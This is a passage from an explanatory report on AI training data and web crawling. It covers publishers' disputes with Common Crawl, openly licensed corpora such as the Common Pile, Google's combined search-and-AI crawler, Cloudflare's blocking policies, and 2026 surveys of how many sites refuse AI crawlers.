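People who audit AI models also need access to training text, because checking whether a model has memorised a passage means searching the text it learned from. Kandpal and colleagues point out that developers who train on unlicensed text can rarely share their datasets freely, and that copyright complaints have already led to takedowns of the Pile, an earlier public dataset. These limits come from copyright law and apply whatever a site's robots.txt permits. They fall hardest on developers who publish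 their data, because outsiders can see less to complain about when a company trains in private.

Publishers reply that Common Crawl has become a supplier to the AI industry. The News/Media Alliance, an American trade association, repeated the accusation of "data laundering" in its *Letter to Common Crawl* (April 2026), meaning that AI companies obtain through a non-profit what they would otherwise have to license. It cited Google's use of C4 and OpenAI's use of the archive for its GPT models. CNN, NBC, USA Today and other publishers used the letter to ask to join Common Crawl's public registry of opt-outs.

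The charge that commercial developers use Common Crawl's archive is well supported. Common Crawl has itself promoted that use, in a 2025 post titled "Why Your Content Needs to Exist in AI Training Data" and a 2026 guide for site owners on staying visible in "the crawl that trains them". Publishers who disallow CCBot are therefore blocking a real source of text for AI developers. It is harder to say the same of publishers who block the Wayback Machine.

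The two sides also disagree about how much of Common Crawl's money comes from AI companies. The Alliance calculated from tax filings that more than 60% of the funds donated in 2024 came from donors tied to AI companies or data brokers, with Anthropic and OpenAI among the largest. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta (2025), had described AI companies' donations as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". Because the Alliance measured a share of donations and Skrenta a share of costs, they could both be right for 2024, but only if that year's donations covered less than half of Common Crawl's costs. Skrenta also says that no donor influences what Common Crawl collects or removes.

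Whether CCBot gets past paywalls is also disputed. Some news sites send the whole article to every visitor and rely on code in the browser to hide it from non-subscribers. Slashdot's *Common Crawl Criticized for 'Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers'* quotes Reisner's article, which reports that CCBot never runs that code and so receives the full text. Skrenta says that CCBot does not log in to sites or go behind paywalls. Both accounts can be accurate if a paywall exists only in the reader's browser, but that will do little to reassure a publisher who charges for those articles.

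Requests to remove old articles have caused the most bitterness. Some Alliance members say they asked for removal more than two and a half years before the letter, without result. Skrenta replies that the archive's file format doesn't allow editing after publication without breaking the files' integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. Reisner found that a search for the New York Times in any crawl from 2013 through 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those crawls contained its articles.

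Digital Content Next, another publishers' trade body, sent Common Crawl a cease-and-desist letter in June 2026. According to *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026), the group understood that Common Crawl had in some cases confirmed compliance and later blamed the cost of solving technical problems. If so, deletion is expensive but possible. The group also objects to having to opt out at all, arguing that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". On that view, even a perfect removal service would not be enough, because Common Crawl should have asked before it copied anything.

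The Alliance wants Common Crawl to forbid AI uses in its terms. This would leave other research alone, which partly meets the complaint that robots.txt cannot specify a purpose. But a ban on all "AI purposes" would also cover a university that trains a small model to study memorisation, and Common Crawl would have trouble enforcing the ban against a developer who reuses a filtered copy from somewhere else.

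### Exceptions, signals and open corpora

Defenders of access have proposed several ways to protect research without simply overriding publishers. One is a copyright exception for text and data mining, which some jurisdictions, including the European Union, have. It lets people copy protected works for automated analysis without the owner's permission. This reduces researchers' legal risk, but it does not by itself stop publishers from blocking their crawlers.

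Website owners could instead use a machine-readable signal to tell crawlers which uses they accept. In June 2025 Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the most widely used open licences, announced CC signals, a framework for stating preferences about AI use and asking for something in return. McKay reported in *Creative Commons Unveils Framework to Signal AI Use Permissions* that an alpha version was due that November.

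In its *Update on CC Signals* (2026), Creative Commons wrote that CC signals would no longer be limited to stating creators' preferences, and that it wanted to address the conditions that had made those preferences "so easy to ignore". It is now working on a legal tool, with an alpha version due in early 2027. Creative Commons has spent two decades persuading people to share, so its loss of confidence in voluntary requests counts against relying on them alone.

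Developers can also avoid the dispute by training on text whose owners already permit reuse. Kandpal and colleagues collected the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, government documents, old books, source code and wikis. They accepted only works in the public domain or under licences that let anyone use, change and share them for any purpose. They concede that people who chose such licences may not have considered AI training.

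Researchers tested the Common Pile, a collection of openly licensed text, by training identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on it and on several other datasets, using 28 billion tokens (word fragments) for each. The model trained on filtered Common Pile text beat those trained on three earlier openly licensed datasets on every benchmark. Compared with a model trained on FineWeb, a leading dataset of unlicensed web pages, it did better on tests of academic knowledge but worse on most others, and was clearly weaker on everyday common sense. This is probably because the Common Pile has few personal blogs, tutorials or pages about hobbies and sport.

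They then trained Comma, a seven-billion-parameter model, on one trillion tokens. It outperformed models of the same size and training budget on more than half of the benchmarks, and was especially good at code. A version trained on two trillion tokens was competitive with Meta's Llama 2 7B, but reaching that total required repeating some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a similar-sized model from Alibaba trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. Licensing alone cannot explain the gap, because Qwen3 had at least 18 times as much training data. Developers now use far more text than the Common Pile can supply without heavy repetition.

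Later work has extended these results, mostly at small scale. *Anchored Decoding (2026)* introduced TinyComma, a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on the Common Pile, which beat other models of its size trained on permissively licensed text but trailed those trained on riskier data. *The German Commons (2025)* assembled 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German. *MixtureVitae (2025)* reported that a 1.7-billion-parameter model performed better when trained on its dataset than on FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb. It used a looser standard, adding synthetic text and material its compilers judged to be low-risk, whereas Kandpal and colleagues excluded text generated by models.

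Open corpora also depend on the archives that publishers are restricting. To build the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for openly licensed web pages and took Stack Exchange discussions and many old books from the Internet Archive. Publishers' refusals do not remove that material, since its owners allow reuse, but the corpus would be harder to build if either archive closed. The Common Pile also cannot replace most current journalism, because it includes news only from outlets that publish under open licences. A system answering a question about last night's council meeting would probably still need the local newspaper's page.

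## The dispute over one crawler for search and AI

Googlebot fetches newspapers' pages for Google Search, and Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode can use the same copies. A newspaper that wants readers to find it through Google therefore also supplies text for Google's AI answers. Cloudflare and several British publishers want crawler separation, in which Google would use different crawlers for search and AI so that a site could allow the search crawler and block the AI crawler. Google says sites can already control how it uses their pages.

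### How one visit serves both uses

Suppose the newspaper reports that the council plans to close a swimming pool. Googlebot fetches the article for the search index. When someone searches for news of the pool, Google lists relevant pages as links, each with a short extract called a snippet. It may also give text from some of those pages to a language model, which writes an AI Overview. The newspaper's server log records one request from Googlebot for both uses.

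The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's competition regulator, links search and AI in the legal definitions of its *Publisher CR Notice*. The notice defines "Search Content" as text that Google collects through Googlebot or any crawler doing the same job. It counts AI Overviews, AI Mode and the models behind them as features of general search, separate from Google's "broader generative AI services".

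In *Explaining Google-Extended*, Rijo (2026) traces the control token to July 2023, when Danielle Romain, Google's vice president of trust, opened a public discussion about new controls for publishers. Google announced the token that September and presented it as a choice about Vertex AI and Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. Almost eight months later, Google launched AI Overviews, which put generated answers on the search page, but did not extend the token to these answers. Site owners who wanted to keep their text out of them had to use controls that also affected their search listings.

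| What the site does | Ordinary search results | AI Overviews and AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Disallows Google-Extended | No change | No change |
| Adds `nosnippet` to a page | A link with no extract | No text from the page |
| Sets a `max-snippet` limit | A shorter extract | Less text from the page |
| Marks passages `data-nosnippet` | An extract without those passages | No text from those passages |
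| Adds `noindex` to a page | No listing | No text from the page |
| Disallows Googlebot | At most a bare link, since Google cannot read the page | No text from the page |

With `nosnippet`, the newspaper could keep its pool story out of an AI Overview, but its link would appear without an extract, unlike competing links. Until 2026, sites had no way to opt out of the AI features and keep their full search listings. Google began testing a control for this in Search Console on June 3, 2026, the day the CMA ordered the company to give publishers effective controls.

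None of these settings applies retroactively. Rijo reports that Google told the CMA it could not feasibly remove text that its search AI models had already absorbed, and the CMA did not require it to.

### Companies with one crawler and companies with several

Microsoft and Apple also run crawlers that serve both search and AI. Apple's opt-out works much like Google's, and Microsoft will start reading a training preference from robots.txt on February 1, 2027, according to Rijo. Publishers have less to lose by refusing either company than by refusing Google. *Google's AI advantage*, a January 2026 Cloudflare post by Palmieri and Hufnagel, says Bingbot's dual role is less significant than Googlebot's because Bing has a small share of the search market. Google has about 90% of the British search market.

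OpenAI and Anthropic each run separate crawlers that a site can block individually. PPC Land reports that Anthropic documented the roles of its three crawlers on February 25, 2026. Cloudflare cites OpenAI as an example of good disclosure in its principles for AI bots, because OpenAI explains what each of its bots is for.

OpenAI and Anthropic had less reason to use one crawler for both search and AI, since neither had a conventional search engine when it began collecting training text. But their separate crawlers do not offer the choice many publishers want from Google, which is to have their pages listed in search without being summarised. ChatGPT's search answers are themselves generated by AI, so a newspaper cannot ask OpenAI to list its pool story as an ordinary link and leave it out of generated text.

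### Google's defence

According to Rijo, Google describes AI in its guidance for site owners as integral to how Search works, and names the robots.txt rules for Googlebot as the way to control crawling for Search. On this view, an AI Overview is another kind of search result, and a site that admits Googlebot has agreed to appear in Google Search, where Google has always decided what results look like.

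AI is hard to separate from search in general. Search engines used machine learning to interpret queries and rank pages long before they generated answers. Lee and Becker acknowledge in *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post for Cloudflare, that "AI can be in anything" and that any cutoff agreed today might be out of date tomorrow.

Publishers object to AI Overviews, blocks of generated text that can answer a question before the reader opens a link. This objection does not depend on a general definition of AI, because it concerns one visible feature. Google can distinguish that feature from the rest of the page well enough to offer a setting for it. Language models may well be integral to ranking, but that does not explain why a site must supply text for generated results in order to appear in ordinary ones.

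Google also argues that it can honour a site's wishes after it has fetched a page. It says that its standard crawlers "always respect websites' choices about how their content is accessed and used", and that it may use the data from one crawl several times. This is reasonable if site owners have a choice about each use, but until 2026 they could not opt out of AI Overviews without harming their search listings.

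Google gave engineering difficulty as a reason for the delay. In February 2026 one of its executives described a separate opt-out for AI Overviews as a major engineering project, but Google was testing one less than four months later. The work may have been hard and already under way, but documents from the US government's monopoly case against Google suggest that the company had other reasons too. According to a report by The Verge, copied on techyes, one exhibit lists several options for giving publishers control. One option would have let publishers stop Google's models from consulting their pages in real time, while leaving their text available to train features such as AI Overviews. Google marked this a "hard red line". Another option, labelled "likely unstable", was to add no controls and let dissatisfied publishers leave Search altogether.

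According to Palmieri and Hufnagel, the CMA called separate crawlers an "equally effective intervention" in its January 2026 proposals but declined to require them after Google objected that they would be too onerous.

A second crawler could also burden websites. If Googlebot made 20,000 requests a month to the newspaper's site and a separate AI crawler fetched the same pages at the same rate, the total would be 40,000. It would stay at 20,000 if the newspaper blocked the AI crawler. If a site allowed both, Google could fetch each page once and share the copy between them, as OpenAI says it may do with its own crawlers. Palmieri and Hufnagel argue that separation need not add traffic and might reduce it, although traffic would fall only if some of Googlebot's current visits are solely for AI.

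Google has divided its crawling by purpose before, introducing GoogleOther in 2023 to take over jobs such as research and development crawls. Search Engine Land reported that Gary Illyes of Google said the company wanted Googlebot's crawls to serve only the search index, and that the change would "free up some crawl capacity for Googlebot". Palmieri and Hufnagel count nearly 20 Google crawlers besides Googlebot. So Google can operate another crawler, but moving research jobs elsewhere is easier than dividing an index that both ordinary results and AI Overviews use. Google would have to build a second index or label each page in the existing one with the uses its owner allows. The Search Console setting already does something like this labeling without a new crawler.

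### What separation would add

Cloudflare wants every AI bot to have one declared purpose. Palmieri and Hufnagel name the Daily Mail Group, the Guardian and the News Media Association, a British trade body, as public supporters of separate crawlers for search and AI. Their main argument is that an opt-out run by Google leaves publishers dependent on Google. Google writes the rules and decides what they cover, and if it ignored a publisher's preference, the publisher would have little chance of finding out. A firewall works whether or not the crawler's operator cooperates. Palmieri and Hufnagel say Cloudflare's customers have complained that Google-Extended and `nosnippet` failed to stop uses they could not control, though they give no examples.

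This argument is weaker than it looks because Google would still have the text. If Google ran a separate AI crawler and the newspaper blocked it, the newspaper would still admit Googlebot, which collects the full pool story because Google needs the words to rank the page. Google could then pass that copy to the model that writes AI Overviews, and no firewall would detect it. Palmieri and Hufnagel say separation would stop Google from accessing data for particular purposes "in the first place", but that is true only if Google keeps the search copies away from its AI systems. Publishers would have to trust Google to do this or rely on a regulator to check.

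Separate crawlers would still let a publisher see in its logs how often Google crawled its site for AI and charge for those visits, which it cannot do when one request covers both search and AI. A regulator could also check a simple rule, for example that text from the search crawler must never enter a training dataset. With one crawler, the regulator would have to trace each page's permissions through Google's systems.

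Cloudflare has also changed what it would count as search crawling. In January, Palmieri and Hufnagel treated grounding for AI Overviews as a purpose separate from search indexing. In July, Lee and Becker defined search crawling as collecting pages so that a system can answer questions about them later. That definition covers AI Overviews, so a Google crawler that fed both the list of links and AI Overviews would count as a search crawler as long as Google did not train models on the pages it collected. That would help publishers who object to training but do little for those who object to AI Overviews.

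Palmieri and Hufnagel also argue that Google has little reason to pay for the text its AI features use, because it can get that text through a crawler that publishers dare not block. In their view, competitors see the largest company in the market paying nothing and become less willing to pay, so using one crawler for search and AI lowers the price that every AI company offers publishers. The CMA agreed on the basic problem in January, writing that Google could use publishers' text for AI results "in a way that its competitors cannot match".

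### The opted-out text in United States v. Google

The best evidence that search gives Google access to text whose publishers have opted out of AI training comes from Google's own witness, Eli Collins, a vice-president of product at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. He testified about the opt-out on May 2, 2025, during a three-week trial on remedies that followed Judge Amit Mehta's 2024 ruling that Google had illegally monopolised online search. *Google can train search AI with web content even after opt-out*, a Bloomberg report published by Deccan Herald, gives the exchange.

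Diana Aguilar, a lawyer for the Department of Justice, asked whether the search organisation could take a Gemini model and train it further on text that publishers had opted out of training. "Correct — for use in search," Collins replied. Because the opt-out applied to DeepMind but not the rest of Google, a newspaper that disallowed Google-Extended to keep its articles out of AI training kept them out of DeepMind's general models, but not necessarily out of the models behind AI Overviews.

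Aguilar then produced an internal document dated August 26, 2024. According to it, Google had started with 160 billion tokens of text and removed the 80 billion covered by publishers' opt-outs. Mehta asked whether opt-outs had removed half the text, and Collins said yes. The search organisation could therefore train on twice as much of this collection as DeepMind could.

The figure covers a collection of 160 billion tokens and does not mean that publishers have withdrawn half the web from Gemini. A collection of that size is small for model training, and even the openly licensed Comma model used a trillion tokens. Rijo also cites a 2024 count by Originality.ai, which sells AI-detection tools, in which 13.6% of the top 1,000 websites blocked Google-Extended. At that rate, losing half the text would be surprising unless the collection contained a lot of news or other professional publishing,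 where refusals are more common. Collins confirmed only that the search organisation was able to train on the refused text, not how much it used or whether its models improved as a result.

Some of Google's advantage does not come from crawling. The same document also listed records of users' search sessions and YouTube videos as data that could improve Google's models. Aguilar showed Collins a comment by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, about training a model on search data, including rankings, to see how much it improved. Collins was not aware of Google having built such a model. Google would keep all of this data if its crawlers were separated.

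Google's lawyer used Collins's testimony to argue that dominance in search had not stopped other companies from competing. Collins said a chatbot will probably get a sports score right without a web index, because its maker has a deal with a supplier of scores. Such deals work for sports scores, which a few companies collect and sell in a standard form, but they work less well for the swimming pool story, since the local newspaper may be the only source and no data supplier is likely to have it.

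### How many more pages Googlebot reaches

Cloudflare has tried to measure Google's advantage from its own network. Palmieri and Hufnagel took a sample of unique page addresses and calculated how many each crawler successfully reached over two months around the end of 2025. Googlebot reached roughly 8% of them. They published the other crawlers' results as multiples; for example, Googlebot reached 1.76 times as many addresses as GPTBot. The last column gives each crawler's approximate share, which is 8% divided by its multiple.

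| Crawler | Operator | Googlebot's multiple | Approximate share of sampled pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | Google | 1 | 8% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 1.70 | 4.7% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI | 1.76 | 4.5% |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | Meta | 2.99 | 2.7% |
| Bingbot | Microsoft | 3.26 | 2.5% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | 5.09 | 1.6% |
| Applebot | Apple | 14.87 | 0.5% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | 23.73 | 0.3% |
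| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | 166.98 | 0.05% |
| CCBot | Common Crawl | 714.48 | 0.01% |
| archive.org_bot | Internet Archive | 1,801.97 | 0.004% |

Google clearly reaches more pages, but these numbers don't distinguish pages a crawler missed because the site refused it from pages its operator never tried to fetch. Only refusals support the claim that Google benefits unfairly from its position in search.

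A good part of Google's lead over OpenAI probably comes from trying to fetch more pages, rather than from sites refusing GPTBot. If both companies tried to fetch the same pages and no site refused Googlebot, sites would have to refuse GPTBot on 43% of those pages for Google to fetch 1.76 times as many as OpenAI (1 divided by 0.57 is about 1.76). *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 17% of sites on Cloudflare blocked AI training in September 2026. If those sites had an average number of pages, their refusals would lead Google to fetch only about 1.2 times as many pages as OpenAI. This rough estimate could be too low, since sites that block may have more pages than most and others refuse through robots.txt alone.

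Even if sites are reluctant to block a crawler, it won't reach many pages unless its operator wants them and pays to fetch them. Bingbot is another example. Few sites block it, because it also serves a search engine. From July 2025 to January 2026, nearly seven times as many users of Cloudflare's AI blocking tool blocked popular AI crawlers such as GPTBot and ClaudeBot as blocked Googlebot and Bingbot. Yet Bingbot reached barely half as many pages as GPTBot.

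The multiples for the non-profit crawlers are even weaker evidence of refusals. Sites would have to block CCBot from 99.9% of the pages Googlebot reaches for refusals alone to explain its multiple of 714. Common Crawl collects far fewer pages than Google because its archive is meant to be only a sample of the web.

Comparing single crawlers also makes OpenAI and Anthropic look further behind than they are. Googlebot collects pages for several purposes, whereas GPTBot and ClaudeBot collect only training text. Cloudflare's comparison leaves out pages that OpenAI's search crawler may have reached but GPTBot did not, along with anything the companies received under licence. It also counts unique addresses, which are a crude measure of useful text. A million near-identical shopping pages would add more to a crawler's total than a national newspaper's entire archive, although the newspaper's articles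 are worth more to a developer.

Cloudflare's business affects the figures more directly. Since July 2025 it has blocked training crawlers by default on many new domains, so part of the gap on its network comes from its own product. GPTBot may have wider access on the rest of the web. Cloudflare also gains if Google has to ask for access. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) announced that the company's payment scheme had reached beta, and Google would be an obvious customer if it could no longer get the text through Googlebot. None of this makes the counts wrong, but outsiders cannot repeat them without Cloudflare's traffic data.

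The trial testimony and the page counts support a narrower claim than Cloudflare makes. Google can use text that publishers have tried to withhold from AI, and at least one collection contained a substantial amount of it. The evidence does not show that most of Google's lead over OpenAI or Anthropic in pages reached depends on this.

### What smaller developers lose

OpenAI and Anthropic can pay for some of the text their crawlers miss, but a new company often can't. *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, a July 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that restrictions will fall hardest on small and new developers, because they lack the resources to negotiate with publishers and arrive after larger companies have already added the same knowledge to their datasets. When a publisher blocks crawlers now, established developers miss only its new articles, while new developers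 also miss its archive.

Licences can add to the problem. A start-up might want to answer questions about local government in a region with ten newspapers. Three admit every crawler, three admit AI companies only if they have paid, and four refuse all AI crawlers. Without paying, the start-up can read three newspapers, while a larger company that has paid can read six. If all ten admit Googlebot, Google's AI Overviews can draw on all of them.

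In this example, the start-up could in principle buy the same licences, but an exclusive licence would prevent the newspaper from selling to it. Outsiders cannot tell how common such terms are, since companies rarely publish their contracts. A non-exclusive licence can have a similar effect. Several large newspapers admit OpenAI's crawlers and block other popular ones, so a developer without a contract is already shut out.

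Crawler separation would reduce Google's advantage over the start-up without giving the start-up any more text. If seven of the ten newspapers blocked a separate Google AI crawler, Google would be left with three until it bought licences, which it could afford more easily than almost anyone. Palmieri and Hufnagel expect a fairer market in which AI developers negotiate for text on equal terms, and publishers might well earn more in such a market. But if Google had to bid for exclusive rights, small developers could end up with fewer newspapers to license than they have now. They would benefit only if publishers sold to several buyers at prices a small company could pay.

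A start-up can also pay a larger company for search results and base its answers on them. This avoids the cost of crawling and negotiating, but it leaves the start-up dependent on a supplier that may sell a competing assistant. The argument that small developers suffer most is persuasive with regard to costs, but it isn't based on any count of developers that closed or changed their plans because sites refused them.

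### Cloudflare's threat to block Googlebot

In July 2026 Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains, tried to use that position to force crawler operators to separate search crawling from AI crawling. In a Cloudflare chart that DeepLearning.AI reproduced, mixed-use crawlers accounted for 36.6% of crawling and search-only crawlers for 8.6%.

On July 1, Lee and Becker announced that Cloudflare would sort AI traffic into search, training, and agents that act for a user, and let site owners treat each kind differently. From September 15, it would consider everything an operator used a crawler for and apply the strictest matching rule. If a site had blocked training, Cloudflare would block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, even if the site allowed search. The rule would also cover customers who had clicked the older "Block AI bots" button, unless they chose otherwise before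 the deadline.

Lee and Becker "strongly encourage" companies to use three separate crawlers. They argue that a company with a combined crawler forces small sites to choose between letting it train on their text and losing their place in search. Under the July plan, Google would have had to separate its crawlers or lose access to every Cloudflare site that refused training.

The plan also put Cloudflare's customers at risk of losing search traffic. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare's AI Crawler Rules Can Block Googlebot* warned that site owners might accidentally block Google Search, because many had turned on the old setting when it affected only AI crawlers. According to Cloudflare's press release, free customers who had not changed their settings by September 15 would also move to new defaults, which blocked training on pages with advertisements. A small shop that had never opened the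 settings page could have lost search visitors to the pages where it earned money from ads.

Cloudflare softened the plan on August 21. Lee wrote in *Say it once* that a mixed-use crawler could keep visiting sites that refused training if its operator met four conditions. The operator had to obey a no-training preference in robots.txt and let sites opt out of AI summaries. It also had to show site owners which of their pages it had made available for training, along with figures on their search results, and show publicly that refusing training did not harm a site's ordinary search results.

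Cloudflare also changed the defaults for new customers. Those who said they earned money from ads would start with a no-training preference, and the rest would start with no blocks. These defaults are looser than the default block on training crawlers that Cloudflare had introduced in July 2025.

On September 15, the day the original rule was due to take effect, Cloudflare added a setting called Disallow AI Training. It writes a no-training preference into the site's robots.txt and blocks crawlers that only collect training text, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot may still fetch the pages for search. Rijo reports that Cloudflare converted existing blocks on training into this preference. Site owners can still choose a stricter setting called Block, which shuts out all three mixed-use crawlers but also removes their sites from those companies'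 search engines.

Cloudflare was in much the same position as its customers. It could technically block Googlebot, but its threat to do so depended on the sites it serves accepting a loss of Google search traffic that few would have wanted. Although 17% of them blocked AI training, fewer than 1% blocked search crawlers.

Under the compromise, Google, Apple and Microsoft keep their combined crawlers, and publishers are asked to trust the companies' word on training. This is close to the arrangement Palmieri and Hufnagel rejected in January. The operators are held to more than they would be under robots.txt alone, since Cloudflare says it will report publicly on how they behave, and a crawler that does not qualify faces a block.

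Cloudflare also seems to have applied its conditions generously. Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the new "Accountable" label as part of a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. But *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* (Southern, 2026) noted that Bing did not yet support the no-training rule in robots.txt. Microsoft was aiming to support it in early 2027. In August, PPC Land had found no major operator that told sites which individual pages it had taken for training. At least Microsoft therefore received the label before it had met all the August conditions.

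That discretion worries people who don't want Cloudflare to set the terms of access to so much of the web. A 2025 commentary in Tech Policy Press raised the possibility that a new AI crawler competing with one of Cloudflare's partners might "conveniently end up on the block list". It offered no evidence that this had happened, and Cloudflare has since published its criteria. But the criteria are easier for Google to meet than for a small search engine that runs one crawler because it cannot afford two. The small company would need to build page-by-page reports for site owners and prove that refusing training does not affect a site's ranking. Until it did, Cloudflare would block its crawler on every site that had chosen Disallow AI Training, including sites that wanted to appear in its search results.

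## How many sites refuse AI crawlers, and which

In counts from 2026, the share of sites that refuse an AI crawler ranges from 3% to 81%. Most of these counts can be right at once, because they cover different kinds of websites and define refusal differently. A newspaper is far more likely to refuse than a shop or a software company.

### The first year of refusals

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) was the first large audit of how refusals spread. It covered about 14,000 web domains behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public training datasets filtered from Common Crawl's archive. The researchers took the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text to each dataset, 3,950 in total after removing overlaps, and added 10,000 drawn at random from the domains that appear in all three. For each domain, they collected monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service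 from the Wayback Machine, covering January 2016 to April 2024.

A domain counted as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one crawler from the whole site. The crawlers belonged to five AI developers, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive. Restricted domains supplied about 1% of the tokens in the three datasets in mid-2023 and 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the domains that supplied the most text, the restricted share of tokens rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% in a year. News sites accounted for much of the increase. Among large news sites, those that refused a crawler supplied 3% of the tokens in 2023 and nearly 45% a year later.

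These percentages estimate how much of the same text a developer would lose if it crawled the same sites again and obeyed every refusal. A new refusal does not remove the copies already in the datasets.

These figures also overstate the loss for most individual companies, since a site counts as restricted if it refuses any one of them. Among C4's largest domains, sites that refused OpenAI held 25.9% of the text, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI training and 4.1% for Meta. Longpre and colleagues think many website owners don't know the smaller developers' crawlers or can't keep their lists current. Some owners tried to block Anthropic but used the wrong name. 4.5% of sites disallowed "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic told the researchers it did not own, but did not disallow its crawler, ClaudeBot.

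Terms of service forbid much more than robots.txt does. In April 2024, sites whose terms ruled out crawling or AI use supplied about 43% of the tokens in C4 and just over half of those in RefinedWeb and Dolma. These estimates are rough. Longpre and colleagues used an automated system to classify the terms, and the RefinedWeb estimate has a margin of error of 30 percentage points either way. Many of the clauses also banned crawling in general rather than AI use specifically, since terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. But the gap between terms and robots.txt is too wide for measurement error to explain, which means many sites forbid in their terms what their robots.txt permits.

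### Sites, pages and tokens

A count of websites gives a site with ten pages the same weight as one with a million. Suppose a web has 100 sites. Five are news sites, each with 4,000 pages of 1,000 tokens, and 95 are business sites, each with 400 pages of 500 tokens. Three of the news sites refuse AI crawlers, and all the other sites allow them. Then only 3% of sites refuse, but they include 60% of the five largest sites and hold 21% of the pages and 31% of the tokens.

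The real web shows a similar spread. The table gives Longpre and colleagues' estimates for April 2024. The domain rows are averages over the three datasets.

| What they counted | robots.txt refuses an AI crawler | Terms forbid crawling or AI use |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 domains with the most text | 38.4% | 64.1% |
| The 500 domains with the most text | 35.0% | 61.0% |
| The 2,000 domains with the most text | 26.5% | 51.2% |
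| Domains chosen at random | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| All tokens in C4 | 5.0% | 43.2% |
| All tokens in RefinedWeb | 6.6% | 52.8% |
| All tokens in Dolma | 5.6% | 52.3% |

News sites and periodicals make up about half of the 2,000 largest sources but only 5% of the random sample, which explains much of the difference between 26.5% and 3.4%. The figures for all tokens are low because most of the text in these datasets comes from smaller sites, which rarely refuse. A publisher can therefore cite the study to say that over a third of the most important sources have closed, while a developer can cite it to say that about 95% of the text is still open.

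### Counts from 2026

The newest large count is the *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) from AnswerIndex, a little-known publisher that releases its data for others to check. On November 25, 2026, AnswerIndex requested robots.txt from the top 10,000 sites in Tranco, a popularity ranking that researchers often use, and could read the file at 6,368 of them. Of these, 17.8% refused CCBot, 16.8% refused GPTBot and 6.7% refused OpenAI's search crawler. Little had changed since the previous count six days earlier, although Fox News had begun to refuse eight training crawlers.

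AnswerIndex first published much higher figures, including 25.2% for GPTBot, because it counted 715 sites as refusing every crawler when their servers had returned error 401 or 403 for robots.txt. It corrected this four days later, since the robots.txt standard lets a crawler treat such a file as missing. The correction is right for counting the rules that sites state in robots.txt. But some of those 715 sites probably do block AI crawlers at the server, so the lower figure may understate how many sites block them in practice.

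The headline figure in Andrews's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* (2026) is probably too high. Andrews studied 11,100 popular sites for Zyte, a company that sells web-scraping tools, and found rules refusing an AI crawler by name on 12.7% of them. Andrews reached four in ten by adding another 27.2% whose asterisk rules he or she described as blocking all automated visitors. But Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), which also covered 11,100 sites, found a blanket `Disallow: /` on only 1.4%. The 27.2% probably includes many sites that close only a few directories, such as an administrator's login page, to everyone. If a quarter of popular sites shut out all crawlers, AnswerIndex would have found far more than 6.7% refusing OpenAI's search crawler.

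Andrews found that 64% of the newspapers in the sample refused an AI crawler by name, compared with 33% of sports sites and 2% to 3% of sites in transport, logistics, printing and utilities. Newspapers were also among the most likely to admit an AI crawler by name, at 10%.

IPTC's ongoing survey checks which of 63 user agents about 500 news publishers refuse. IPTC does not date the latest run, but its write-up refers to guidance from March 2026. The most refused agent was CCBot, at 41.3% of publishers, followed by ByteDance's Bytespider at 38.5% and GPTBot at 38.1%. About half of the publishers (50.9%) refused none of the 63 agents, while 24.2% refused more than 20.

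Larger publishers refuse more often. FT Strategies, the Financial Times's consulting business, read the files of 70 major publishers on July 14, 2026, and found that 57 (81%) fully blocked at least one AI crawler. All 70 gave Googlebot at least some access. FT Strategies chose these publishers partly because they were involved in public debates about licensing and crawlers, so they are not typical of the industry. Similarly, the marketing company BuzzStream found that 79% of top news publishers refused at least one training crawler, as Southern reported in January 2026.

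Young software companies, whose websites exist mainly to be found, are at the other extreme and rarely refuse AI crawlers. For *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026), Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 business-software and financial-technology companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator. They got a usable result from 569 sites on October 7, 2026. Eighteen (3.2%) refused a training crawler and three (0.5%) refused an AI search crawler. The researchers run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers, a conflict of interest they declare. They fixed their counting rules before collecting the main sample.

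| Sample | Date | Refuse GPTBot (training) | Refuse OAI-SearchBot (search) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 major publishers (FT Strategies) | July 14, 2026 | 56% | 23% |
| About 500 news publishers (IPTC) | Undated, 2026 | 38.1% | 20.0% |
| 6,368 popular sites (AnswerIndex) | November 25, 2026 | 16.8% | 6.7% |
| 569 start-ups (Mehri and colleagues) | October 7, 2026 | 1.9% | 0.5% or less |

In every sample, more sites refuse OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, than its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot. Many publishers use the separate names to treat the two differently. Of the 70 publishers in FT Strategies' sample, 23 blocked GPTBot and left OAI-SearchBot at least partly open. Readers can infer little about publishers' contracts from these public rules. The Spanish newspaper El País blocks Perplexity's crawler even though the newspaper's owner has a partnership with Perplexity, perhaps because a partner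 can receive articles through a private feed.

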